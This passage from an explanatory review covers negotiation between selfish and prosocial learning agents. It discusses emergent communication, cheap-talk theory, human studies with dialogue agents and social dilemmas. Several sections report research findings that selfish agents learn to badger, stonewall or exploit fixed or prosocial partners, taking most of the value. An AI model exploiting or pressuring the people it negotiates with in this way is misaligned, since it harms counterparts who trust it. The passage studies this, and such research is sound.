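The random limit should therefore reduce but not remove the advantage. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2021) reran the game with selfish agents and found that the first mover still had an advantage under the random limit. The original paper reports roughly equal shares for selfish agents that see each other's proposals, so the two experiments differ on how much turn order matters in practice.

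Evidence from language models is also mixed. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), the model that moved first in an ultimatum game with several turns was much more likely to win. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested newer models on supply contracts and found that proposing first made almost no difference. Buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they proposed first and 52.8% when they proposed second. Patience, meaning how much of a deal's value each side kept per round of delay, mattered much more. The buyer's share averaged 40.2% when the seller was much more patient and 70.9% when the buyer was. These models followed prompts and were not trained against each other, so the result may not carry over to agents that learn to exploit the rules. An experiment that pairs a selfish agent with a prosocial one therefore needs to have each agent move first in some runs and second in others.

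### Two selfish agents, two prosocial agents

Cao and colleagues first trained agents in pairs with the same objective. They ran training for 500,000 batches of 128 games and averaged the results over 20 random starts, so these figures are much more dependable than the single set of scores for each contract pairing. The table gives the two agents' combined payoff as a fraction of the highest possible total, which requires every item to go to the agent that values it more.

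| Pair | Proposals only | Messages only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two selfish agents | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Two prosocial agents | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

If values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, an item is worth 5 points on average to a given agent and about 6.8 to whichever agent values it more. A crude division therefore gets the pair about 73% of the maximum, whether one agent takes everything or they split every kind of item in half.

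The selfish agents do well against that benchmark when proposals are visible. They score 0.87, which they can reach only by trading items according to value. Each gets a little over half of what it would get from the whole pool. Both agents ask for more at first, and on a scale where 1 is the whole pool, agent A's final payoff is 0.24 below its opening demand and agent B's is 0.18 below.

With messages alone, the selfish pair scores 0.75, about what one would expect if one agent took everything. Cao and colleagues report that one agent does take the whole pool, and that the two alternate at random in doing so. This is probably because the proposals are hidden. An agent that can't see a proposal can't refuse the greedy ones and accept the fair ones, so the proposer loses nothing by asking for everything. The agent that accepts gets zero, the same as if the game had run out of turns. It has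 no reason to keep conceding and no visible offer to hold out for, which would explain why neither agent settles into one role.

The fair division thus depends on an agent being able to see a bad offer and refuse it. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes a later version of the game without any refusals. Both agents know all the values and bid for each kind of item at the same moment, from 0 to 5, and an agent with bid $p_a$ and value $v_a$ gets

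$$r_a = \frac{p_a\, v_a}{\max(5,\; p_a + p_o)}$$

where $p_o$ is the other agent's bid. Take two items, one worth 10 to the first agent and 1 to the second, the other the reverse. If each bids 5 on its favourite and 0 on the other item, both get 10. An agent that bids 5 on both while its partner stays modest gets 10.5. If both do this, each gets 5.5. Naive selfish learners in that version bid high for everything and do badly against themselves. Piche and colleagues later built a text version of the same game for language models.

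Two prosocial agents do best with messages alone, scoring 0.99, but they already score 0.95 without any communication. Their objective explains most of that. An agent that knows nothing about its partner can keep every item it values at 6 or more and leave the rest. If values are evenly spread, this rule alone gets about 93% of the maximum. A selfish agent never learns such a rule because it gains nothing by leaving an item behind. Selfish agents score 0.75, which is 0.24 less than prosocial agents with messages, but only 0.04 of that difference clearly comes from talking.

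Oddly, prosocial agents did slightly worse with visible proposals than in silence, scoring 0.93. When they always had ten turns, pairs with proposals alone did better than silent pairs. Cao and colleagues infer that the agents were slowly learning to use proposals as a code for their values, which takes more turns than making a serious offer. Agents with both proposals and messages scored 0.92, which Cao and colleagues attribute to training, where agents seem to settle on using proposals before the messages acquire any meaning.

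The 0.99 may be hard to reproduce. ASAPP Research's *emergent-comms-negotiation* (2017), an unfinished reimplementation, got about 0.83 from prosocial agents with messages alone, less than the 0.90 it got from silent ones. Its selfish agents went from about 0.25 to at least 0.80 when the programmers reduced the bonuses for random behaviour. There were few runs, and some were still improving when the programmers recorded them, so they aren't strong evidence against an average over 20 starts. But they suggest that a low score can reflect a poorly chosen training setting as much as an agent's objective.

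### Reading the messages

Cao and colleagues used a probe to test whether the messages mean anything, since a high score with messages doesn't prove that they do. The probe is a separate network, trained to predict each agent's values and the proposal the agents finally accepted from the full exchange of symbols and the item pool. If it can predict agents' values in games it hasn't seen, the messages must contain information about those values.

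| Messages from | A's values guessed | B's values guessed | Accepted proposal guessed | Proposal guessed from the pool alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two selfish agents | 21% | 25% | 94% | 94% |
| Two prosocial agents | 26% | 81% | 80% | 57% |

A probe that sees neither the messages nor the pool guesses 20% of the values correctly. Seeing the messages between selfish agents hardly improves its guesses, and most of those messages are one symbol repeated. The proposals selfish agents accept are easy to guess from the pool alone, but only because the proposer always asks for everything in it.

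Messages between prosocial agents carry information, but nearly all of it comes from B. A repeats one symbol whatever its values are, while B uses many symbols to tell A what it values. A then compares B's values with its own and proposes the best division. The agents specialise as speaker and listener even though they have the same objective. This is efficient because only one of them needs to know both sets of values.

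### How far interests have to diverge

Economists call messages like these cheap talk. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) lists three properties of cheap talk: sending it carries no penalty, it does not commit the sender to anything, and it has no inherent link to what the sender does. The proposals in Cao and colleagues' game are different because an accepted proposal becomes the outcome.

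Cao and colleagues see their result as confirming a theorem from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). They take the theorem to mean that no communication should be expected once interests diverge by a finite amount, which is too strong. Crawford and Sobel conclude that messages become less precise as the parties' preferences move apart, but can stay informative despite some conflict.

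A simple case shows how. A sender knows a number $t$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose a number as close to $t$ as possible, while the sender wants it to choose $t + b$. The sender can't credibly report $t$ exactly, because it would always exaggerate. But suppose it can only say "low" or "high", with the line between them at $a$. A receiver that believes it chooses the middle of the range, either $a/2$ or $(1+a)/2$. A sender whose number is exactly $a$ must find both choices equally good, so its favourite number has to lie halfway between them:

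$$a + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{2} + \frac{1+a}{2}\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{1}{2} - 2b$$

With $b = 0.1$, the line falls at 0.3, and the sender has no reason to lie about which side its number is on, because the only exaggeration available is larger than it wants. Once $b$ reaches 0.25, there is no such line, and the receiver learns nothing from the messages.

Two selfish agents dividing fruit have partly opposed interests, since each would like everything, but they share an interest in each getting the items it values more. The theory therefore allows useful talk between them, though it doesn't guarantee it even between prosocial agents. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain that there is always an equilibrium in which the sender babbles and the receiver ignores it, even if the two want exactly the same thing. The sender has no reason to say anything meaningful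 if nobody listens, and the receiver has no reason to listen to babble. Farrell and Rabin consider this absurd for people who already share a language, but networks that begin with meaningless symbols have no shared language, so they start training by babbling.

Noukhovitch and colleagues give reasons to think that the rules of the game, as well as the agents' selfishness, explain why selfish agents fail to communicate. They could not reproduce the original result for selfish agents with messages alone. In their version, agent A does better by not revealing its hidden proposals, so it has no incentive to send informative messages. When they changed the rule for accepting proposals, selfish agents did communicate. In a simpler game, they also found that partly competing agents can learn to communicate using standard learning algorithms, and that they communicate more when their interests agree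 more.

Language models already share a language, so they don't have to invent a code. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of models bought resources from a common pool, each prompted to maximise its own reward. If together they tried to buy more of a resource than was available, both got nothing. In the scenarios with the most conflict, talking beforehand raised their joint reward from 18.0% to 63.2% of the maximum. Much of the gain came from avoiding these collisions, which the pairs did in 21.8% of rounds without talk and 69.5% with it. Avoiding a collision benefits both agents, so talk helped mostly where their interests agreed. Still, the result shows that agents pursuing only their own reward can benefit from non-binding messages if they already share a language.

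### One agent and ten partners

To mix the objectives, Cao and colleagues trained one fixed agent with a community of ten. For each batch of games they drew one member at random, let it play the fixed agent, and updated both. Either one or five of the ten members were prosocial and the rest were selfish. In half of the conditions the fixed agent also received a name tag, a number from 1 to 10 that identified its partner but didn't reveal the partner's objective.

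After training, they measured how well the fixed agent did against only the prosocial members. For a selfish fixed agent, the table gives its payoff as a fraction of what it would get from the whole pool, so 1.00 means it got every item it values.

| Fixed agent's position and number of prosocial partners | Proposals, no tags | Proposals, tags | Messages, no tags | Messages, tags | Both, no tags | Both, tags |
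|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one of ten | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| A, five of ten | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| B, one of ten | 0.76 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| B, five of ten | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Even the lowest figure, 0.76, is far above the slightly more than half that a selfish agent gets from another selfish agent when both see the proposals. The advantage also doesn't depend on moving first. When partners see proposals but no messages and there are no tags, A does better than B with one prosocial partner but worse with five.

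Name tags make a large difference when proposals are visible and almost none when agents can only exchange messages. This is probably because a selfish partner that can see a greedy proposal will refuse it, while a prosocial one may accept. A selfish agent that can't tell them apart has to make an offer that works reasonably well with both, so it asks prosocial partners for less than they would concede. With tags, it can ask each partner for as much as that partner will accept. When proposals are hidden, partners can't refuse only the greedy ones, so the agent does best by asking for everything, whoever its partner is.

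The fixed agent learns to tell its partners apart from the results of its own games. Each tag selects a list of adjustable numbers, called an embedding, which the network receives along with the pool and the values. Only games with a given partner can change that partner's embedding. If greedy proposals to a partner keep succeeding, training moves its embedding towards numbers that make the network greedier. The embeddings of partners that concede therefore move in a similar direction, while those of partners that refuse move elsewhere. When Cao and colleagues plotted the trained embeddings in two dimensions, selfish and prosocial partners formed separate clusters, even in some conditions where the tags didn't improve the agent's payoff.

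A prosocial fixed agent gained little from tags. Its joint reward with prosocial partners was between 0.90 and 0.98 of the maximum in every condition. The 0.98 came when agent A had five prosocial partners and messages but no tags, and this was the only community that developed a working language. But the partners used the symbols differently. Correlations between partners' frequency rankings of symbol pairs ranged from −0.22 to 0.27, so agent A seems to have learned several codes at once. Cao and colleagues suspect that tags discourage language because an agent that can already identify cooperative partners has less need for their messages.

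Although they are called a "community", the members never played each other, only the fixed agent. Every prosocial member facing a selfish fixed agent had therefore trained only with that agent, as the prosocial agent in the mixed contract pair had with its selfish partner. The figures show how much a prosocial agent learns to concede under these conditions, but not how the same selfish agent would do against a prosocial agent that had learned to bargain with someone else.

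Cao and colleagues also don't tabulate the prosocial partner's payoff. When the selfish agent scores 1.00, readers can work it out, because the only items left are ones the selfish agent values at zero, so the partner usually gets nothing. At 0.81, the partner's payoff depends on which items the selfish agent gave up. Those items hold about a fifth of the value available to the selfish agent, but they could be worth a great deal or very little to the partner.

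The prosocial agent's training gives it little protection, because giving items away does not in itself lower its reward. In the game with five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry, the best possible total is 77 points. If a prosocial B lets a selfish A take everything, A gets 76 points and B gets none, but B's reward is only one point below the maximum.

Conceding can also lower the prosocial agent's own reward, which is the total payoff to both agents. In the game with four peppers, five cherries and one strawberry, A valued each item at 1, 7 and 9 respectively, and B, the prosocial agent, valued them at 7, 0 and 10. If A takes everything, the total is 48 instead of 73, so B loses about a third of its reward and all of its individual payoff. But if A refuses every other division, B still learns to accept, because it would otherwise get a reward of 0.

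## Learning to compromise from the training partner

The prosocial partners of Cao and colleagues' selfish agent had practised only with it, which may be why they conceded so much. An experiment has to vary an agent's reward and its practice partner separately to tell their effects apart. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained six agents this way in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, then had 583 people negotiate with them in English. Only one agent learns at a time in their design, so it isolates how a learner adapts to a given partner, which is one half of concurrent training.

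### A partner that accepts almost anything

The DealOrNoDeal task comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), in which two players chat to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each of them. Some items are worth something to both, so they can't both get 10. If they fail to agree, both get 0.

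Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues between people and trained a network to imitate them. They then used REINFORCE to train one copy of this network to maximise its own points, with a second copy as its partner. They kept the second copy fixed because the messages drifted away from human language when both copies learned.

In the table, the agent's average score comes first and its partner's second. The last agent also plans ahead. Before each message, it simulates how the conversation might continue after ten possible replies.

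| Agent | Scores against the imitation model | Deals | Scores against people | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 5.4 and 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 and 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Selfish learner | 7.1 and 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 and 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Selfish learner that plans ahead | 8.3 and 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 and 4.2 | 57.2% |

Selfish training raised the agent's score against the imitation model from 5.4 to 7.1, but lowered its score against people from 4.7 to 4.3. The agent had learned to rephrase the same demand on every turn. This worked on the imitation model, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

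About 80% of the human dialogues ended in a deal, so a model that imitates them mostly learns to agree. Chawla and colleagues give an example with two books, one hat and three balls. The hat was worth 7 points to the imitation model and the books were worth nothing. The selfish agent asked for the hat and all the balls, and the model accepted, which left it with only the books. The agent rarely loses anything by being stubborn with such a partner, so it has no reason to learn to compromise.

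### Two rewards and three partners

Chawla and colleagues tried changing the agent's reward and changing its partner. For the reward, they used a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 to describe how people feel about unequal outcomes. If the agent gets $x_i$ points and its partner gets $x_j$, the reward is

$$U_i = x_i - a\,\max(0,\; x_j - x_i) - b\,\max(0,\; x_i - x_j)$$

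The agent loses $a$ points for each point it is behind and $b$ points for each point it is ahead. The selfish agents have $a = b = 0$, and the fair agents have $a = b = 0.75$.

Fair agents are prosocial in that their reward depends on the partner's points, but they behave differently from agents trained on the sum. When a fair agent is ahead, its reward is $0.25x_i + 0.75x_j$, so a point for its partner adds three times as much reward as a point for itself. When it's behind, its reward is $1.75x_i - 0.75x_j$, so each point for its partner lowers its reward. Suppose a deal is worth 10 points to one side and 4 to the other. A fair agent that got the 10 would have a reward of 5.5, less than the 6 it would get from an even split at 6 points each. A fair agent that got the 4 would have a reward of −0.5 and would do better with no deal, whereas an agent trained on the sum would accept the 4.

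Chawla and colleagues trained their agents in three stages. The first produced the imitation model. In the second, a selfish agent and a fair agent each trained against that model. The selfish agent is the same as Lewis and colleagues' learner, so it's the standard selfish agent here. The third stage added four more agents, one for each combination of reward (selfish or fair) and second-stage partner (selfish or fair). All six learners started as copies of the imitation model and played nearly 16,000 games. A conversation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure, and both sides scored 0.

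### What people got from each agent

Each of the 583 people negotiated once, with one of the six agents.

| Agent's reward | Training partner | People | Agent's points | Person's points | Joint points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitation model | 97 | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 100 | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 97 | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 | 5.2% |
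| Selfish | Imitation model | 96 | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 90 | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 103 | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 | 9.7% |

The selfish agent that trained against a selfish partner failed to reach a deal half as often as the standard selfish agent did. On average, it also got more points for both itself and the person. Both agents were trained with the same reward, so the difference comes from the training partner or from luck in training, since there was only one agent of each kind.

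The evidence that people gained is much stronger than the evidence that the agent did. People got about 1.5 points more from this agent than from the standard one, several times the standard error of about 0.3. The agent gained only 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error, and Chawla and colleagues found no significant differences between the six agents' own points. An owner who cares only about the agent's points therefore has little evidence for choosing one of the six over another.

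The standard agent's stubbornness earns it more points when it does get a deal. In games that ended in agreement, it averaged 6.96 points, compared with 6.54 for the selfish agent trained with a selfish partner, which made up for its smaller share by reaching more deals. People averaged 6.85 points in agreed games with that agent, up from 5.86 with the standard one. They gained more than the agent gave up, so Chawla and colleagues conclude that it also learned to find better trades. Their example is less impressive than they suggest. A person who valued only the book got it and a hat, while the agent took the ball and two hats for 7 points. The deal wasn't Pareto-optimal, because the person's hat was worth nothing to them and a point to the agent.

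People were less satisfied with the outcome when they negotiated with the selfish agent trained with a selfish partner than with the fair agents, even though they earned slightly more. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their satisfaction at 3.96 for that agent, 4.23 to 4.33 for the fair agents and 3.63 for the standard agent. Conversations with selfish agents were also longer, and Chawla and colleagues suspect that those agents bargained harder.

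The failure rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2017. After a conversation, each side separately enters the deal it thinks they made. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues counted conflicting entries as a failure. In Chawla and colleagues' study, the entries conflicted in nearly 30% of cases, mostly through mistakes, and the researchers corrected these by hand. This may be why the standard selfish agent failed with a third of people in the 2017 study and a fifth in Chawla and colleagues' study.

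### Separating objective from partner

Changing either the reward or the training partner cut the standard agent's failure rate by more than half. The rate fell from 19.8% to 5.2% when the agent had a fair reward but still trained with the imitation model, and to 9.7% when it kept the selfish reward but trained with a selfish partner. The choice of partner made almost no difference to how often fair agents failed.

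Whether a fair or a selfish objective left the other side with more points depended on the training partner. The fair agent left people with a point more than the selfish agent when both had trained against the imitation model, but 0.6 points less when both had trained against a selfish agent. Averaged over all training partners, people got 5.73 points with fair agents and 5.16 with selfish ones, which obscures this reversal.

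Training with a fair partner made a selfish agent worse, and its negotiations failed with 24.4% of people, more than any other agent's. When Chawla and colleagues had the agents play each other, the selfish agent scored 8.4 against its training partner's 4.7, while two copies of that partner got about 6.6 each. The selfish agent exploited its partner even though the fair reward penalises falling behind. The partner had trained against the agreeable imitation model and its weights no longer changed, so it couldn't learn to resist.

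Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, had earlier compared the two kinds of fix on the same task. They found that a selfish agent learns to badger a fixed partner that has never seen badgering. To fix this, they updated the partner during training. Whenever the learner did something unfamiliar, an expert model demonstrated how to respond, and the partner trained on these demonstrations. Averaged over 20 training runs, the learner trained this way reached more deals than the ordinary selfish learner, and more of them were Pareto-optimal. It also gained a bigger lead over its partner than an agent whose training alternated between reward and imitation. In a separate test, they kept the partner fixed and gave the selfish learner a bonus reward for Pareto-optimal deals. It reached more deals, but a smaller share of them was Pareto-optimal.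 They suspect that the learner earned this all-or-nothing bonus too rarely to learn from it.

### What a failed deal teaches

A selfish partner can teach compromise because failed deals lower the reward. Lewis and colleagues' recipe, which Chawla and colleagues reused, subtracts the running average score $\mu$ from the score $r$ of each game. A message sent at step $t$ of a conversation with $T$ steps gets the credit

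$$\gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r - \mu), \qquad \gamma = 0.95$$

If the agent has been averaging 5 points, a failed negotiation counts as −5, and training makes every message in it less likely, especially the last ones. Negotiations rarely fail against the imitation model but often fail against a stubborn partner, and then the agent gets positive credit only when it finds an offer its partner will accept. The agent also starts as a copy of the imitation model, which already concedes, so it doesn't get stuck like two agents that never concede.

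Language models that haggle over prices show similar behaviour. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a buyer became greedy, reached deadlock and then learned to concede. But Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues found in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) that training favours closing deals, even on worse terms, if sensible walk-aways and bad deals both earn zero.

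### Selfish agents that meet as strangers

A selfish training partner makes an agent more willing to compromise, even though selfish strangers in the contract game agreed only 59% of the time. Chawla and colleagues' games between agents help explain this. The table gives the joint points of selfish agents, averaged over 388 games per combination. On the diagonal, an agent plays a copy of itself.

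| Selfish agent trained against | Imitation model | Fair agent | Selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 2.2 | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| Fair agent | 5.8 | 1.7 | 11.4 |
| Selfish agent | 11.5 | 11.4 | 11.6 |

All three have the same objective, yet the joint score ranges from 1.7 to 11.6. Two standard selfish agents averaged a joint score of 2.2 across all games and 12.7 in the games where they reached a deal, which implies that they agreed in only about 17% of games. By the same calculation, two copies of the agent that trained against a selfish partner agreed in about 81% of games.

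Whether an agent learns to compromise seems to depend on whether its training partner gives way. Both agents in the 59% match had learned from their training partners that holding out works, and the standard selfish agent had learned the same from the imitation model. The selfish agent in the third stage instead faced a partner that wouldn't change, so it had to do all the adapting, like a learner in hold-or-concede whose partner always holds. By fixing the partner, Chawla and colleagues decided in advance which agent would have to adapt.

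In hold-or-concede, the agent that adapts gets 1 point to its partner's 3. Here, the selfish agent scored 5.7 to its training partner's 5.9. When two sides value items differently, they can trade, so conceding one item needn't mean a much smaller share overall. The selfish agent also did well across all six opponents, including itself, averaging 6.2 points. The fair agent that trained with a fair partner also averaged 6.2, though Chawla and colleagues call the selfish agent superior. The selfish agent's results were steadier, ranging from 5.5 to 6.9, compared with 4.6 to 7.6 for the fair agent.

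Selfish agents can also learn to reach agreements when both sides are trained together. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had the language model GPT-3.5 play both sides of DealOrNoDeal, with each side trying to maximize its own points. After each round, they trained the model on the dialogues with above-average scores, which excluded failed negotiations. Over ten rounds, its agreement rate rose from 6.8% to 96.4% with itself and from 13.3% to 76.5% with people. But the untrained model had failed mainly because it lost track of the items and submitted proposals that didn't match. Much of the improvement probably came from learning to play the game properly, so it is weaker evidence of learning to compromise.

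### Guessing the partner's type

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a selfish agent should train with many kinds of partner and learn when to push and when to give in. They tried to train one, but training became unstable once the partner was no longer fixed. *EpiAgent* (2026) describes a more recent attempt with a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, which plays both buyer and seller in negotiations over the price of an item, so its partner changes throughout training.

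Each side privately receives one of three personas in its prompt. A patient bargainer concedes slowly and is willing to walk away, an urgent one concedes quickly to secure a deal, and a balanced one is in between. The personas don't change the reward, which depends only on the agent's own price and is zero if there is no deal. Before each move, the model guesses its opponent's persona and price limits, then uses the guess to choose the move. Training alternates between guessing and choosing moves. A guess earns a higher reward if it makes the opponent's next message easier to predict, so the model never needs to see the opponent's real persona.

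The researchers tested the trained EpiAgent against five opponents, including a copy of itself. Rewards ranged from 0, for a price at the agent's own limit, to 1, for a price at its target. EpiAgent averaged 0.09 as buyer and 0.32 as seller, compared with 0.04 and 0.25 for a model trained with the same algorithm but without the guessing step. When EpiAgent made guesses but was trained only on its choice of moves, its average as seller fell to 0.20.

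The researchers also replaced the trained model's guesses about its opponent's persona with random or true personas to see how much the guesses mattered. Against one untrained opponent, the buyer's reward was 0.01 with a random persona, 0.16 with its own guess and 0.20 with the true persona. The seller's rewards were 0.41, 0.43 and 0.51, so its own guesses were hardly better than random ones. Cao and colleagues' name tags served a similar purpose, but EpiAgent has to work out its opponent's type from the conversation.

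Every method in the comparison trained with the same personas, so these results don't establish that varied partners make better bargainers. The model without the guessing step did worse than EpiAgent even though it trained with the same variety of partners, so the difference must come from something else, most likely EpiAgent's ability to read its partner. The average rewards combine prices with failed deals, so they don't show whether EpiAgent walked away less often or got better prices.

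## Prosocial learners in stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas

In most of the bargaining experiments so far, a prosocial agent paired with a selfish one did worse than its partner. In a stag hunt, however, one prosocial learner can leave both agents better off. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved this for simple versions of the game and then tested it with deep networks. In a prisoner's dilemma, a prosocial learner paired with a selfish one ends up with the lowest possible payoff.

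### One prosocial hunter

Two agents each choose between hunting a stag and gathering mushrooms. Catching the stag takes both of them. An agent that gathers gets 3 whatever the other does, and an agent that hunts alone gets 0.

| | B hunts | B gathers |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A gathers | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In a stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both agents to hunt and also for both to gather. Both prefer to hunt together, so they have nothing to bargain over, but the risk of hunting alone can keep them from doing so.

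Let $p$ be the probability that the partner hunts. A selfish agent gets $4p$ on average from hunting and 3 from gathering, so it hunts only if $p$ is above 75%. An agent that maximises the sum of both payoffs counts 8 if both hunt, 3 if only one does and 6 if neither does. It hunts if

$$8p + 3(1-p) > 3p + 6(1-p) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \tfrac{3}{8}$$

or 37.5%. Its threshold is lower because an agent that gathers while its partner hunts leaves the partner with nothing, and the selfish agent ignores that loss.

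Peysakhovich and Lerer give a formula for any stag hunt. Let $h$ be the payoff when both hunt, $m$ when both gather, $g$ for hunting alone and $c$ for gathering while the partner hunts, with $h > c \ge m > g$. An agent that puts weight $\alpha$ on its partner's payoff and $1-\alpha$ on its own will hunt if its partner does so with a probability above

$$p^* = \frac{(m-g) - \alpha\,(c-g)}{h+m-g-c}$$

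This threshold falls as $\alpha$ rises. Their theorem follows, that making either agent more prosocial enlarges the set of starting points from which learning leads to joint hunting. An agent whose $\alpha$ exceeds $(m-g)/(c-g)$ hunts whatever its partner does, and one such agent is enough to bring the pair to the better equilibrium.

In the game above, that last guarantee is of little use because it requires $\alpha = 1$, meaning an agent that gives no weight to its own payoff. But suppose mushrooms are scarce, so that two gatherers get only 1 each while a lone gatherer still gets 3. The required $\alpha$ is then one third, so an agent trained on the sum of payoffs ($\alpha = 0.5$) always hunts. Its selfish partner gets 4 by hunting and 3 by gathering, so it learns to hunt too.

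Even with the original payoffs, one prosocial agent can change the outcome. Suppose both agents use the update rule from the hold-or-concede game, again with a step size of 0.1, and start by hunting 60% of the time. If both are selfish, each has a partner below the 75% threshold, so both hunt less with each update, and after five updates neither hunts at all. If one is instead trained on the sum of both payoffs, its rate rises to 78% on the first update while the selfish agent's falls to 54%. The selfish agent's partner now hunts more than 75% of the time, so the selfish agent starts to hunt more too. After seven updates both always hunt, and each gets 4 instead of 3.

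A mixed pair that starts at 50% does not learn to hunt together. The selfish agent's hunting rate drops below 37.5% before the prosocial agent's reaches 75%, and then the prosocial agent's rate falls too. With very small learning steps and equal starting rates, the agents learn to hunt together if they start above 75% in a selfish pair, about 53% in a mixed pair and 37.5% in a prosocial pair.

The prosocial agent's readiness to give up hunting also keeps a selfish partner from profiting from it. If its partner always gathers, hunting alone would lower their combined payoff from 6 to 3, so the prosocial agent gathers too and each gets 3.

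### From a matrix to grids and Pong

Peysakhovich and Lerer first trained policy-gradient agents on a matrix game in which joint hunting earns each agent 2 points, gathering earns 1 and hunting alone loses $g$. With $g = 2$ this is the game above with 2 points taken off every payoff. They trained 100 pairs for each setting over 2,000 rounds and made 5% of all moves random to keep the agents exploring. Then they kept one agent fully selfish and varied how prosocial the other was. Pairs with one prosocial agent ended up hunting together more often than pairs with none. A larger penalty for hunting alone made joint hunting rarer. This matches the formula, which gives a selfish agent a threshold of $(1+g)/(2+g)$, approaching 100% as $g$ grows, and an agent trained on the sum of both payoffs a threshold always half as high.

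They then built four games in which hunting and gathering each take a long sequence of moves that the agents have to discover. The first three take place on a 5 × 5 grid. The fourth is a modified version of the Atari game Pong, which the agents learn from the raw screen image.

| Game | Safe behaviour | Risky behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Markov Stag Hunt | Pick plants for 1 point each | Step on the stag together for 5 points each, but lose points if alone |
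| Harvest | Pick young plants for 1 point each | Wait for a plant to mature, when picking it gives both agents 2 points |
| Escalation | Leave the marked path early | Keep stepping onto marked squares together for 1 point each, with a penalty if the partner leaves first |
| Escalation Pong | Let the ball go early | Keep the rally going for 1 point each per hit, with a penalty if the partner drops the ball |

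In the last two games, when one agent breaks off a streak or rally, the other takes a penalty that grows with how long it lasted. Continuing to cooperate therefore gets riskier with each step, but each step is still worth only one point.

Peysakhovich and Lerer compared one agent's own payoff when neither agent was prosocial, when only that agent was, and when both were. All agents started from random networks and learned by playing each other. In each of the three grid games, making just one agent prosocial raised its own payoff. The effect was weakest in the Markov Stag Hunt and much clearer in Harvest and Escalation. Someone who controls one agent and cares only about its payoff can therefore do better by training it to value its partner's payoff too. As Peysakhovich and Lerer state, this depends on the partner still being able to learn, since a partner with a fixed policy of gathering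 will not switch to hunting in response.

In Harvest, changing how long plants stay young affects how often agents learn to wait, even though the payoffs of both equilibria stay the same. It changes how many of the possible policies amount to waiting, and so how likely the agents are to stumble on one. Agents can therefore fail to learn a good equilibrium just because it's hard to find, which the matrix game can't show.

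### The same learner in a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each agent chooses whether to cooperate or defect.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A selfish agent gains 1 point by defecting, whatever its partner does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Cooperating raises the two agents' total by 2, again whatever the partner does (6 instead of 4, or 4 instead of 2), so an agent trained on that total always cooperates. When paired with a selfish learner, it gets 0 and its partner gets 4.

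In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that puts a weight of $\alpha$ on its partner's payoff gains $4\alpha - 1$ from cooperating, whether the partner cooperates or defects. Any agent with $\alpha$ above one quarter therefore cooperates unconditionally. In the stag hunt, a prosocial agent stops hunting when its partner won't join in, because hunting alone lowers the pair's total payoff. Cooperating with a defector raises the total, since the cooperator loses 1 point and the defector gains 3, so an agent that maximizes only the total keeps cooperating.

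The table compares payoffs in the two games, assuming that the agents in the stag hunt start out hunting 60% of the time.

| Pair | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish agents | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
| Selfish and prosocial | 4 and 4 | 4 and 0 |
| Two prosocial agents | 4 and 4 | 3 and 3 |

The prosocial agent does worse in the prisoner's dilemma than in hold-or-concede. Conceding to a holder was the best reply for its own payoff, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 at any time by defecting.

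Peysakhovich and Lerer object to researchers using "coordination" and "cooperation" interchangeably for these games. In a stag hunt, the best joint outcome is an equilibrium, so a selfish learner that arrives there will stay. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, so a selfish learner will move away from it even if a prosocial partner cooperates in every round.

### Six learners in three repeated games

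Agents that meet repeatedly could in principle protect themselves by cooperating only with partners that cooperate. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), tested whether learners with various moral rewards come to do this. They drew the rewards from moral philosophy:

| Learner | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
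| Selfish | Its own payoff |
| Utilitarian | The sum of both payoffs |
| Norm-following | −5 for defecting if the partner cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 minus the difference between the payoffs divided by their sum |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
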